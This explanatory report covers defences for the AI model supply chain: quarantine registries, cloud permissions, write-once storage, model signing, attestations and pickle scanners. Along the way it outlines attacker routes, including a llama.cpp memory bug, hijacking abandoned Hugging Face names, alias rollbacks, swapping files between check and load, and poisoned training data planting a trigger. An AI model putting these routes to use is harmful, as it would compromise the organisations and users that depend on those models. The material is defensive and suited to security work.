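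This matters because opening a GGUF file can be harmful. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in the llama.cpp code that reads GGUF files. A number in the file could grow too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the program could then read or write memory outside the proper area. Attackers can sometimes use such a bug to run their own code. The developers have fixed this one, and the earlier header check might have stopped some files that exploited it. But the header check is also a parser and could have bugs of its own, and the trial run still opens every file that passes the earlier checks in llama.cpp.

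SecAI confines the trial run. The server uses no graphics driver, accepts connections only from the same machine and can make only a restricted set of system calls, which are requests to the operating system. The service can't read home directories. SecAI-Hub adds that the model can't reach the network because the server program has no function for making outgoing connections. This fairly describes the program as written, but an attacker who exploits a memory bug can run their own code.

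These measures don't clearly protect the token either. Its usual location is outside the home directories, and making the file system read-only doesn't stop a program from reading it. If the operator passes the token to the watcher in an environment variable, programs the watcher starts will normally inherit it unless the code removes it first. SecAI-Hub doesn't specify whether the trial server runs under a separate account, which could keep it from reading the token file. A separate account wouldn't help if an attacker took over the watcher itself, for instance through a scanner running inside it.

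With the token and the watcher's access to the registry's folder, an attacker could:

- put a new file in the folder and promote it without any of the seven checks;
- overwrite a trusted model and promote it again with the new file's digest, so that later digest checks pass;
- restore a revoked model whose file is still on the disk;
- revoke or delete every good model and stop the service.

The registry wouldn't prevent the first of these, because its rules allow promotion straight from the acquired state. Its quick-start instructions show a user promoting a model with one command that contains no scan results. The digest check proves that the file on disk is the one the caller asked for, but an attacker can easily compute the digest of their own file. The operating system has a separate monitor that compares models with a signed list every 30 seconds. It might notice an overwritten file,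 depending on how the list changes after a legitimate promotion.

An attacker who had the token without access to the folder could restore revoked models or remove good ones, but could not supply a file of their own.

Fairly modest changes would make the system safer. As in the ideal design described earlier, a separate promoter would hold the promotion token and have the only write access to the registry's folder, and the watcher's own token would let it submit only a digest and a verdict. The registry could also reject any file without a recorded scan and require a different token for revocation.

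SecAI protects better against a compromise that begins elsewhere. The registry service doesn't run models, can write only to its own folder and has no access to outside networks. On the full operating system, a malicious model that reaches the runtime has no internet connection by default, which would make it hard to send stolen data out.

### What the project leaves out

The threat model assumes one owner and one machine. The project summary of *SecAI OS* excludes attacks by a malicious user, because the system has only one user. It also excludes compromised firmware, the low-level software that starts a computer, and some ways of spying on a graphics card's memory. Excluding malicious users is reasonable for a person running models at home, who has little reason to sabotage their own system. But a company has many users, and with one shared token and no user identities in the log, it could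 neither enforce two-person approval nor find out which employee promoted a file.

SecAI-Hub's *Security Policy* for the registry also warns that the registry alone doesn't provide the protection of the full system, which depends on the quarantine pipeline, the sealed runtime and limits on outgoing traffic. A company that installed only the registry would get the states and the token, but no scanning. The operating system's separate *Security Policy* asks people to report bugs in llama.cpp, graphics drivers and outside libraries to their maintainers. Open-source projects commonly do this, but SecAI's users can still be affected by those bugs, including any in llama.cpp, which the trial run depends on.

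SecAI-Hub lists 1,583 automated tests, including some that simulate attacks. These tests check that the code behaves as the developers intended, but the developers publish no figures for how many malicious models the pipeline catches or how many good ones it rejects. Neither the registry nor the operating system has any published security advisories, though the project is so small that this may only mean few people have looked for flaws.

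## Permissions and write-once storage on a cloud platform

A cloud platform lets an organisation give each program its own account and rights, whereas SecAI relies on a single shared token. One published design combines the cloud data and AI platform sold by Databricks with a model scanner from the security firm HiddenLayer. Both firms have a commercial interest in the design, so their product documentation is a better source on how the parts behave than the article recommending them.

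### From download to registration

In *Deploying Third-party models securely with the Databricks Data + AI Platform*, Pamulapati, Wells and colleagues recommend scanning an outside model on download, in the registry, whenever a new version appears, and before production. HiddenLayer supplies the scanner as a notebook, a document of code that users can run by hand or on a schedule. If the model passes, someone registers it in Unity Catalog, the Databricks system that controls access to data and models. A colleague then approves it, and a workflow deploys it to dedicated machines with restricted network access.

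The article doesn't specify where the file sits between download and registration. The obvious place is a *volume*, Unity Catalog's term for a storage area holding ordinary files. In Unity Catalog, catalogs contain schemas, and schemas contain volumes, tables and models. Suppose an organisation creates three catalogs called `quarantine`, `verified` and `production`. The 16 GB example would go into a volume in `quarantine`. An analysis worker would then scan the files, package them and register the result as version 1 of a model in the same catalog.

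Registering in quarantine matters because the automatic scan comes after registration. Pamulapati and colleagues suggest starting a scan with a webhook, a message a system sends when an event occurs, but note that webhooks don't work with models in Unity Catalog, the registry they recommend. HiddenLayer's integration uses a scheduled notebook instead. According to HiddenLayer, the notebook looks for new model versions, sends each one to the company for scanning and records the outcome as tags on the model. One tag holds the scan's status (pending, done or failed) and another holds a threat level from safe to critical. HiddenLayer's *Securing AI on Databricks* describes the scans as running in the background.

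Anyone with permission to load the new version can do so before the scan finishes. If the version is in `quarantine`, only the worker and the promoter have that permission. The promoter should copy a version only when its status is "done" and its threat level is "safe", and should refuse to copy it if a tag is missing. The worker needs a network connection to HiddenLayer, so the organisation can't block all of the worker's outgoing traffic.

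Other scanners can work on the files before registration. Palo Alto Networks' *Scan a Model from Object Storage* describes a tool that downloads a model from a storage bucket, such as one on Amazon S3, and tests it against the customer's rules. A model fails only if it breaks a blocking rule. The tool records violations of other rules without failing the model, so a promoter that checks only for a "pass" may approve a model with known problems.

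### Copying a model between catalogs

Databricks usually advises moving training code between environments and retraining the model in production. This doesn't work for an outside model that the organisation can't retrain. For models that are too expensive to retrain, Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* describes a command that copies a model version from one catalog to another. The caller needs the EXECUTE privilege on the source model and must own the target model.

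Both requirements give the promoter more power than it needs. EXECUTE allows its holder to load a model as well as download its files, so the permission doesn't stop a carelessly written promoter from opening a pickle file. The target's owner can delete approved versions, which Databricks can't restore, and move the aliases that determine which version a service loads. In Databricks' example, the same users therefore control both promotion and deployment.

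Databricks later introduced a narrower privilege, CREATE MODEL VERSION. According to Databricks' *Unity Catalog privileges reference*, it lets its holder register a new version of an existing model but not load, change or tag the model. An organisation should test whether the copy command accepts this privilege in place of ownership. If it does, an attacker who stole a promoter account could still add a bad version but couldn't delete the good ones.

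### Approval by tag

Databricks can also automate the steps from registering a model to deploying it, as its *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* explains. The feature is still in public preview. Each new version starts a job that evaluates the model, waits for approval and then deploys it. The approval task always fails on the first run because the version doesn't yet have a tag with the value "Approved". When an approver clicks a button, the platform adds the tag and resumes the job.

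The job evaluates the model before anyone has approved it, and starts with the model owner's credentials. Databricks warns that a user who is only allowed to register versions can therefore run arbitrary code in the job, and recommends running it under a service account with minimal permissions. Even then, the same job handles both the evaluation of an untrusted model and its deployment. For outside models, it would be safer to run the evaluation in quarantine, under an account that cannot deploy.

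Tags are weak evidence of approval unless the organisation controls who can set them. By default, anyone with the APPLY TAG privilege on a model can write "Approved" by hand. Databricks also offers *governed tags*, which only named people or groups may set. A company could require one such tag from its security team and another from its lawyers, or bar the model's owner from approving. It should protect HiddenLayer's result tags in the same way, so that a developer can't change "critical" to "safe".

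Some companies keep the approval step outside the platform. Microsoft, which hosts a version of Databricks on its cloud, describes a job that notifies an external build system, which deploys the model after a person approves it there. The build system then holds the promoter's credentials, so it needs the same protection as the promoter.

### What each identity can reach

The following table applies these privileges to five identities. An administrator creates the empty models in advance, so no other identity needs the right to create one. All five also need the basic privileges USE CATALOG and USE SCHEMA, which don't by themselves give access to any files.

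| Identity | Quarantine store | Verified store | Production store | What an attacker who takes it over can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader | WRITE VOLUME | None | None | Can add, change or delete files waiting in the volume, but not registered versions |
| Analysis worker | READ VOLUME; EXECUTE, CREATE MODEL VERSION and APPLY TAG on models | None | None | Can read everything in quarantine, and can register a hostile model and tag it "safe" for the promoter to copy |
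| Promoter | EXECUTE on models | Ownership of models | None, if a second promoter handles deployment | Can add any model as an approved version and permanently delete approved models |
| Model server | None | None | EXECUTE on its own model | Can copy that model's weights, read users' requests and falsify answers, but cannot change the stored model |
| Administrator | MANAGE | MANAGE | MANAGE | Can do all of the above in every store, after granting itself the missing privileges |

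The second promoter needs EXECUTE in the verified store and ownership in the production store. Developers who test approved models need EXECUTE in the verified store only.

The downloader has broader permissions here than in the ideal design, because WRITE VOLUME allows adding, changing and deleting files, and Databricks lists no privilege for adding alone. An attacker who controls the downloader could therefore swap a shard after the scan. To keep such a swap from affecting the package, the worker should copy the files out of the volume, then scan and package that same copy.

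The administrator's row is the most worrying. MANAGE doesn't include the right to load a model, but its holder can grant themselves that right with a single command. Databricks leaves MANAGE out of its ALL PRIVILEGES bundle, partly to prevent this kind of escalation. The bundle is still too broad for daily work because it includes loading a model, tagging it and registering new versions, and it expands automatically whenever Databricks adds a privilege.

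Privileges also pass down the hierarchy, so a team granted EXECUTE on a whole catalog can load every model in it, including models added later. A narrower grant can cover just one model. Databricks' *Manage privileges in Unity Catalog* includes an example that gives one team access to a single production model. (The command refers to the model as a function because Unity Catalog classes models as functions.) If an organisation keeps its quarantine and verified stores in one catalog, granting developers EXECUTE on the whole catalog would let them load untrusted files.

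### Folders, buckets and accounts

Separate catalogs restrict only users who go through Unity Catalog. The model files are in cloud storage, which has its own permissions, and someone with direct write access there may be able to change a model without any Databricks privileges.

Folders are the weakest way to separate files in cloud storage. Amazon S3 stores files as named objects in containers called *buckets*, and a folder is just a group of objects whose names start with the same text. A permission rule for `models/quarantine/*` covers untrusted files, but if someone shortens it to `models/*`, it covers the verified ones too. Both folders also share the bucket's settings, and anyone who can edit the bucket's policy can change who has access to both.

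With separate buckets, each store has its own policy and its own rules for keeping old versions. A mistake in the quarantine bucket's policy doesn't expose the verified bucket, but an administrator of the cloud account can still change both policies. Databricks supports separate buckets by letting an administrator with the right privilege choose a different storage location for each catalog.

Separate cloud accounts can have separate administrators, so an attacker who gains full control of the quarantine account has no automatic rights over the verified one. The promoter has permission to read from the quarantine account and write to the verified one. The protection disappears if the same person administers both accounts, or if one Unity Catalog installation has credentials for both. Separate Databricks workspaces don't help much, because Unity Catalog applies one set of permissions across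 all workspaces in a Databricks account.

More accounts mean more credentials and bills to manage. Because malicious files run in quarantine, a small company could reasonably give quarantine its own account and keep the other two stores in separate buckets in a second account.

### Four kinds of read-only

Engineers use "read-only" for several protections that stop different people.

A *read-only mount* blocks writes through only one path to a file. On Linux, mounting attaches a file system to a directory, and an administrator can attach the same files to a second directory with writing switched off. The original directory remains writable, according to *mount(8)*, the Linux manual page for the command. If a model server reads the shards through `/models`, an attacker who takes over the server can't alter them there, but another program can still change them through the original path. An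 attacker with administrator rights can also remount the directory with writing allowed. Even a read-only mount can change the disk, because the common ext4 file system may finish interrupted writes while mounting.

The store enforces a *policy that denies writes*, whatever machine the request comes from. The model server in the table has no write privilege, so Unity Catalog rejects its changes. This is the most useful everyday protection, but anyone with the right to edit permissions can change the policy.

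The Linux kernel feature *fs-verity* checks a file's contents every time a program reads them from disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes the method. For one of the 4 GB shards, the kernel divides the file into about 977,000 blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a SHA-256 digest of each. It packs those digests into about 7,630 new blocks, 128 to a block, and computes a digest of each new block. These digests fill 60 more blocks, whose own digests fit into one. The digest of that last block depends on every byte of the shard. This structure, called a *Merkle tree*, takes up about 1/127 of the file's size, or 126 MB for the whole 16 GB example.

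Once the fs-verity hash tree exists, nobody can open the file for writing. If someone alters the file's data on disk another way, the affected block no longer matches the tree and the read fails. An ordinary digest check when the server starts wouldn't detect a change made an hour later. The kernel can also report a file's fs-verity digest almost instantly, whereas computing an ordinary digest means reading all 16 GB.

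Someone could still delete the shard and replace it with a different one that has its own valid tree, and every read would succeed. To detect this, a trusted program has to compare the file's fs-verity digest with one that the organisation approved, or check a signature on the digest. The fs-verity digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the registry should record both. Copying the file to another machine doesn't copy the protection, which also can't detect changes made in memory, such as those made by the GPT-2-XL payload.

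*Write-once storage* prevents anyone from altering or deleting a saved version for a set period. It protects that version from some people with high privileges, including a promoter who owns the models.

### Object Lock and its two modes

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers write-once storage called Object Lock. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the feature works only in buckets that keep every version of an object. Whoever sets a lock chooses one of two modes.

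| Question | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delete a locked version early? | Anyone with a special bypass permission, by including a bypass header in the request | Nobody, including the account's root user |
| Who can shorten the lock? | Anyone with the same permission and header | Nobody |
| Who can extend the lock? | Anyone with permission to set retention periods | Anyone with permission to set retention periods |
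| What else removes the protection early? | An administrator can grant themselves the bypass permission | Somebody can delete the whole AWS account |

The AWS web console adds the governance-mode bypass header by default, so an administrator with the bypass permission can delete a model there without taking a separate step to override the lock. Governance mode therefore protects well against mistakes by ordinary users but poorly against a stolen administrator account.

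Compliance mode also prevents administrators from deleting locked files. If an organisation approves a model and later has to erase it, for example because it reproduces personal data, the organisation can block access to the file but can't delete it. An attacker who can set retention periods could also lock large files for many years and leave the organisation to pay for storing them. A bucket policy can prevent this by capping the retention period.

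Neither mode stops somebody from adding a newer version. Suppose the help desk loads an object called `shard-1.safetensors`, whose approved version is locked for a year. If an attacker with write access uploads a different file under the same name, S3 keeps the approved version but makes the new file the current one. When the help desk next requests `shard-1.safetensors` by name alone, it gets the attacker's file. An ordinary delete request also succeeds. It adds a marker that makes the object appear to be gone, although the locked version remains.

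Object Lock preserves a good copy for recovery, but other controls must determine which copy a service loads. The service should request a specific version and check its digest, and only the promoter should be able to add versions.

A *legal hold* is a lock without an end date, but anyone with permission to place a hold can also remove it. What AWS calls variable retention is probably more useful for models, because nobody knows at approval how long a model will stay in service. The organisation places a hold when it approves the model and releases the hold when the last service stops using the model. If the retention period is one year, the file stays locked for a year after the hold is released, so investigators can still examine it if a fault is discovered late.

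An organisation using Databricks would need to test whether the platform works with locks on the storage it manages. Keeping a locked master copy in a separate bucket makes this test unnecessary, but uses extra storage.

### Storage and delay

If the organisation keeps each of 50 versions of the example model in all three stores, it needs 3 × 50 × 16 GB, or 2,400 GB, compared with 800 GB for a single store. Separation adds 1,600 GB, not counting any locked master copies or quantised versions.

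Most of those copies serve no purpose. If the verified store keeps all 50 versions, quarantine keeps the latest 2 and production keeps the latest 3, the total falls to 55 copies, or 880 GB. Locks can delay these deletions, because nobody can delete a version locked in compliance mode until its retention period ends. A short lock in quarantine and a long one in the verified store would free storage sooner while still protecting the verified versions.

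Delay can be a bigger problem than the cost of storage. Copying 16 GB over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes at least 128 seconds, so two promotions add only four or five minutes. Scanning and approval take longer. If the scanning notebook runs once an hour, a scan takes 10 minutes, and the second approver takes two hours to respond, an urgent fix could wait more than three hours. These times are illustrative, and a behavioural test could add days.

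Because of these delays, the usual emergency response is safer if it does not depend on promotion. When a deployed model is faulty, its operator can return to the previous approved version, which is already in the production store, while the replacement goes through its checks. If the previous version has the same fault, the operator may have to switch the service off.

The organisation can write a shorter procedure in advance for the few fixes that can't wait. This procedure might start the scan immediately and postpone some behavioural tests, but still require the digest check and the second person's approval. The approval should expire after a few days, so that someone has to complete the postponed tests or withdraw the model.

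## Names, digests and signatures: the reuse of abandoned model names

Permissions and locks protect the files in a store, but a service still has to request a file, and most software does so by name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that a stranger can take over a name on a public hub while programs and cloud catalogues still rely on it. Both work for Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

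### Abandoned names on a public hub

Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's name, as in `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. When a user or organisation deleted its account, the account name became available for anyone to register. A program that still referred to the old name would then download whatever the new owner had published under it.

If the original owner deletes the account, downloads fail until somebody else takes the name, so users have some warning. A takeover is harder to notice after a transfer. Suppose one company buys another and moves the acquired company's models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so users have no reason to change their code. If the company later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, any model the stranger publishes under an old model name takes priority over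 the redirect, and users' downloads switch to it without ever failing.

The hub is designed to deliver whatever files are currently at an address, so the stranger doesn't need to break into it or alter anyone's file. The mistake is to treat the address as proof of what the files contain or who made them.

### The affected catalogues

Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found that both catalogues still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each catalogue, they registered an abandoned name, published a model containing a test payload under that name, and deployed the model. On Vertex AI, the payload gave them access to a container with limited access to the customer's cloud. On Azure, it gave them the permissions of the endpoint, the machine serving the model. They removed both payloads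 afterwards and describe no case of a criminal using this method.

They also found models with reusable names on Kaggle, Google's data science site, but reported no takeover there. Thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, including some popular ones, referred to such names.

After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose author's account no longer exists and blocking their deployment. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no change by either, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained. A daily scan may miss a name that a stranger registers between scans, because an account with that name exists again by the next scan. To catch this, Google would have to check that the account is the same one as before.

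Vertex AI put a green tick beside models that Google had verified as deployable. The tick was tied to the model's name, so it remained when the files under that name changed. Under Brandes's rule, a model from such a catalogue scores at most 1 for control, because the files under its name can change without review.

### The gap between check and use

Checking a file does not protect a program that later loads a different one. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The gap between the check and the load can last months, as with Google's tick, or only seconds.

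Suppose a server checks the digests of the example model's four shards before loading them, and each digest takes 10 seconds to compute. After verifying the first shard, the server takes 30 seconds to check the other three, then opens the first again to load its weights. Another program with write access could have replaced the file during those 30 seconds, and the server would load the replacement.

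The server can close this gap by reading each shard into memory once and using those bytes both to compute the digest and to build the model. If it doesn't have enough memory, it can copy the shards to a directory where no other program can write, then check and load the copies. The Linux feature fs-verity also helps because it checks the data at every read from disk.

A smaller gap remains inside the machine, because large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) while the main processor usually computes the digests. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that an attacker with access to GPU memory could change the weights after the check. They also warn that slow checks encourage operators to reuse a saved result, which is no longer valid once somebody changes the file.

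### Moving an alias without changing a file

Registries let a team attach a label, or *alias*, to one version of a model. If the help desk always loads the version labelled "production", the team can switch it to another version by moving the label, without editing the help desk's settings. Tags in code repositories serve a similar purpose. An attacker can also move the label, changing which version the help desk loads.

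In this example the digests are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Date | Event | "production" points to | Change to stored files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The team deploys version 1 | 7a2e | The promoter adds version 1 |
| 3 March | The team deploys version 2, which fixes a leak of customer data | b91c | The promoter adds version 2 |
| 20 May | Somebody moves the alias back to version 1 | 7a2e | None |
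| 21 May | The help desk restarts and loads version 1 | 7a2e | None |

From 21 May the help desk leaks customer data again. Version 1 still has the digest that the team approved in January, and any signature on it is still valid. Write-once storage has also worked as intended, preserving the faulty version for investigators.

This is a *rollback*, a return to an old version. Operators can't ban rollbacks outright, because rolling back is also the usual emergency response to a faulty model. They need a way to tell authorised rollbacks from unauthorised ones.

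An organisation can replace the movable label with numbered, signed deployment records. Record 1 contains the digest 7a2e and record 2 contains b91c. The help desk stores the highest number it has accepted, so once it has accepted record 2, it refuses record 1. If the team needs version 1 again, the deployment promoter checks that nobody has revoked it, gets a second person's approval, and then signs record 3 containing digest 7a2e.

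The help desk has to store the last record number somewhere that survives a restart. A newly installed server has no stored number and would accept record 1 even after record 2 was issued, so each record should also have an expiry date. With these checks, moving a label is no longer enough for an attack to succeed, but an attacker who can sign a new record can still get past them.

### Pinning a digest

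For programs that download models directly, Saraf and Balassiano recommend *pinning* the download to a particular commit, a saved state of the model's repository. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a version-control system that computes each commit's identifier from its contents. A stranger who takes over the name therefore can't, in practice, offer different files under the old identifier, so the download fails instead of fetching the stranger's files.

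The pin has to be the full commit identifier, because the same setting also accepts branch and tag names, which can later be changed to point to a different commit. Attackers changed release tags this way in the repository of Trivy, a security scanner, in March 2026. A pinned model can also depend on something unpinned, for instance if its Python file downloads a tokenizer by name from another account.

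Saraf and Balassiano also recommend scanning models for sensitive services and then copying them into the organisation's own storage, so that the services no longer depend on the hub. They advise searching code for model names, including in default settings and comments. A developer may pin the main download and overlook an example notebook that a colleague later copies into production.

A pin does not help if the first copy was bad, for instance because a stranger had already taken over the name. SecAI's trust on first use has the same weakness.

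### One signature for all the files

A *signature* links a digest to whoever controls a signing key. A publisher could sign each of the example model's seven files separately, but an attacker could then combine the current weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends signing a *manifest*, a list of all the files and their digests.

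The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has developed a standard way to sign models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of its signing tool in April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the OMS format as a standard in June.

The publisher of the example model would sign it like this:

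1. The tool computes a digest for each of the seven files.
2. It writes a manifest with seven entries, each consisting of a file path and a digest. With SHA-256 the digests total 224 bytes.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check the signature in a separate file.

The signature file is separate so that the tool works with any model format and doesn't have to change the model. Because each file has its own digest, the tool can compute several at once, and a user who needs only the safetensors files can check those and ignore the pickle versions in the same delivery.

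The publisher can use an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or "keyless" signing through Sigstore, a public signing project. In keyless signing, the publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as a company email address, and receives a certificate that is valid only briefly, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log, where a company can look for signatures made in its name without permission.

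To verify the model, the user's program first checks that the signer is on the organisation's list of trusted identities. It then checks the signature, recomputes the digest of each file and rejects the model if any digest doesn't match the manifest.

A signature check must confirm who signed the files. A stranger who takes over an abandoned account can sign hostile files with their own key, and a program that accepts any valid signature will approve them. IBM's instructions for its Granite models avoid this by having users specify the exact IBM identity and the service that confirms it.

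If an attacker adds an eighth file, such as a Python module that the loading library imports automatically, the seven original digests still match, so the verifier has to reject any file not listed in the manifest. IBM's instructions reasonably exclude Git's own files from the check, but each exclusion leaves a place where an unchecked file could be stored.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of model signing. It has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks signed models with a badge, and users can verify the files with the OpenSSF tool. NVIDIA advises users to check the tool's digest as well, because an attacker could replace the tool with one that approves any file.

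One of NVIDIA's examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows only that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, so a user who wants proof that they match Meta's original also needs a signature from Meta.

Other adoption is more tentative. IBM calls model signing an experimental feature and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle as a hub that has integrated the standard, but describes the work there as an experiment with a prototype. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classed the tool as alpha software in October 2025. An organisation that accepted only signed models in 2026 would therefore have to exclude many publishers, or sign models itself after checking them.

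In the Kaggle prototype, the hub automatically signs each upload with the uploader's identity on the hub. This is easy for publishers, but if the hub let strangers register abandoned names and the certificates contained only the name, a new owner's signature would appear to come from the old owner. To prevent this, the hub would need to retire old names or put a permanent account number in each certificate.

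### Checking at load time

CoSAI recommends verifying a model after download and again just before loading it into memory. Checking a signature is quick, but computing the digests of a large model is slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that this took up to 26 seconds for GPT-2-XL on a workstation processor, depending on the hash method. At that rate, the 16 GB example would take about 48 seconds. Signing the short record containing the digest took about 9 milliseconds on a GPU.

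A 48-second delay is acceptable for a server that restarts once a week, but it matters more for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises. Spoczynski and Melara estimate a delay of several minutes for a 100 GB model.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, computes the digest on the GPU after the weights arrive there. Their fastest design was 11 to 269 times faster than computing the digest on the CPU. With SHA-256 the speedup was smaller, at most 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that algorithm. For GPT-2-XL, this design needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory. A simpler design, which first copied all the weights together, needed extra memory equal to the size of the model.

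Checking the weights in GPU memory also covers changes that a file digest misses, such as those made by the GPT-2-XL payload. If the publisher had signed a digest of the correct weights, Sentry's check should find the difference. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that the software doing the check is sound, and a payload already running on the machine might disable it. The check also fails if the loader deliberately converts the weights to another number format, so the organisation would need a separate signed digest for that version.

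### Attestations at the promotion gate

A signed manifest identifies the files but doesn't record what anyone did to them. An *attestation* is a signed statement, tied to an artefact's digest, about how the artefact was made or checked. For example, a scanner could attest that on 2 March it examined a file with digest b91c and found no executable code. If somebody replaces the file, the statement doesn't apply to the new one.

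In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that checks such statements before promotion. They divide the statements into training claims and release claims. Training claims cover the datasets, code, software versions, settings and hardware used to make a model. Release claims cover the file format, any embedded code, scan and test results, and the permissions the model needs when it runs.

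The gate checks the file formats and blocks unsafe loading. It then verifies any signatures and attestations that came with the files and scans them. An organisation can also supply evidence from a trial run, such as attempted internet connections. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

If the example model arrived with pickle shards and no signature, the gate would quarantine it. The record would list what was missing and a possible remedy, such as converting the shards or obtaining a signature. If a trial run then showed an unexpected network connection, the gate could block the model altogether.

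Tan and colleagues plan to measure the delay at each stage, but their four-page position paper contains no results. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) gives measurements for a different system and much smaller files. Building, signing, attesting and verifying a small AI package took a median of 4.51 milliseconds on an Apple processor. The paper also estimates that verifying signatures on packages from npm, a public code registry, adds 100 to 500 milliseconds per package, depending on the network connection to a public log. For a 16 GB model, both times would be short compared with the time needed to compute digests and scan the files.

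Staff time may be the larger burden. Few publishers supply attestations, so a strict gate would quarantine most models and leave staff to decide each case, while a lenient one would admit models with little evidence. Tan and colleagues intend to count policy exceptions and false alarms, which would help an organisation choose between a strict and a lenient gate. They also plan to report the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. That figure could overstate the protection, since a policy can raise a warning without blocking the model.

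Attestations are easier to introduce inside one organisation, because it controls both the scanner and the gate. The analysis worker can sign the file's digest and its verdict, and the promoter can check that the message came from an approved worker. An attacker who takes control of the worker can still use its key to sign a false verdict.

### Signed claims can be false

CoSAI describes attestations as claims by an identified party that users can choose whether to trust. If a claim turns out to be false, the signature helps users assign responsibility, and they can stop trusting the party that made it. But somebody has to discover the falsehood first, which may be difficult. For example, a publisher can sign a list of training datasets that leaves one out, and a user with only the finished weights usually cannot tell.

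A model can also be dangerous when the claim is true. If the publisher of the example model unknowingly trained it on poisoned data, all seven digests would match and the signature would be valid, but the model would still contain the planted trigger. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Sharif writes in a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, that signing stored model files doesn't cover the origin of the training data or the answers the model later gives.

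NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so the signature can't reveal a change that an insider made between training and signing. CoSAI recommends one attestation when training ends and another at publication, so that anyone comparing the two digests can see whether the files changed in between. Neither attestation would reveal an insider's tampering during training, although requiring several people to sign makes it harder for one person to act alone.

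## What scanning at the gate catches and misses

An attestation can prove that a scanner approved a file, but it is only as reliable as the scan. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams measured how often model scanners are right. Most of their test files came from the Hugging Face Hub, which is also the best documented example of scanning at scale.

### What the Hub scans and what users see

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a malware scanner checks every file in a repository at each commit. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) names the tools. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, checks all files, and another scanner lists the functions that each pickle file imports. Two security firms, Protect AI and JFrog, supply scanners built for models. Hugging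 Face announced a link to the VirusTotal malware service in October 2025.

Users see the results as badges beside the files. According to Hugging Face, a file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If any file is unsafe, the site shows a warning and advises the repository's owner to remove the file. For pickle files, it also lists the imports so that users can judge them, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes.

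The warning is a label, and people can still download the file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them, with these results from the Hub's pickle scanner:

| Hub's result | Files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

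The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. One model with such a file had about 600,000 downloads a month, so blocking these files would have inconvenienced many people without protecting anyone. Blocking the "caution" files too would have removed about a third of everything the Hub had scanned. Labelling files instead of blocking them is a defensible choice for a public site that doesn't know what its users will do with them.

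A warning label on a model does not stop software from loading it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models flagged in Protect AI's public database. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in more than 5,000 projects. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 projects and was the starting point for 24 fine-tuned models. None of the recurring patterns the researchers extracted from this code included a step that verified a model's origin or cleaned the file before loading it. Many of the flagged models may be harmless, as Qin's 21 were, but the same code would also load a malicious one.

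Some hubs don't offer labels. In a 2025 comparison of five frameworks and five hubs, Digregorio and colleagues noted that Kaggle didn't publicly document any malware or pickle scanning of user-contributed models.

An organisation's own gate can be much stricter than a public hub because it handles far fewer files, and each one has a requester who can answer questions or look for a safetensors version. The gate can withhold a file until every scan has finished, and keep it blocked if a result is missing. It should also scan the organisation's own copy instead of relying on a badge from the Hub.

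### Reading a pickle file without running it

A *static* scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It collects the names of the functions the file would import and compares them with a list.

ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. This produces few false alarms, but whoever writes the list has to think of every dangerous function in advance. Python's libraries contain many functions with harmless-sounding names that run a command or open a file internally, and an attacker can call one of those instead.

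Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted functions and rejects everything else. This blocks unfamiliar functions, but also harmless models that use a library the list leaves out. PickleScan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, has one list of permitted functions and another of banned ones. It reports functions on neither list as unknown and leaves the user to decide. Users may stop reading these warnings after seeing enough of them about harmless functions.

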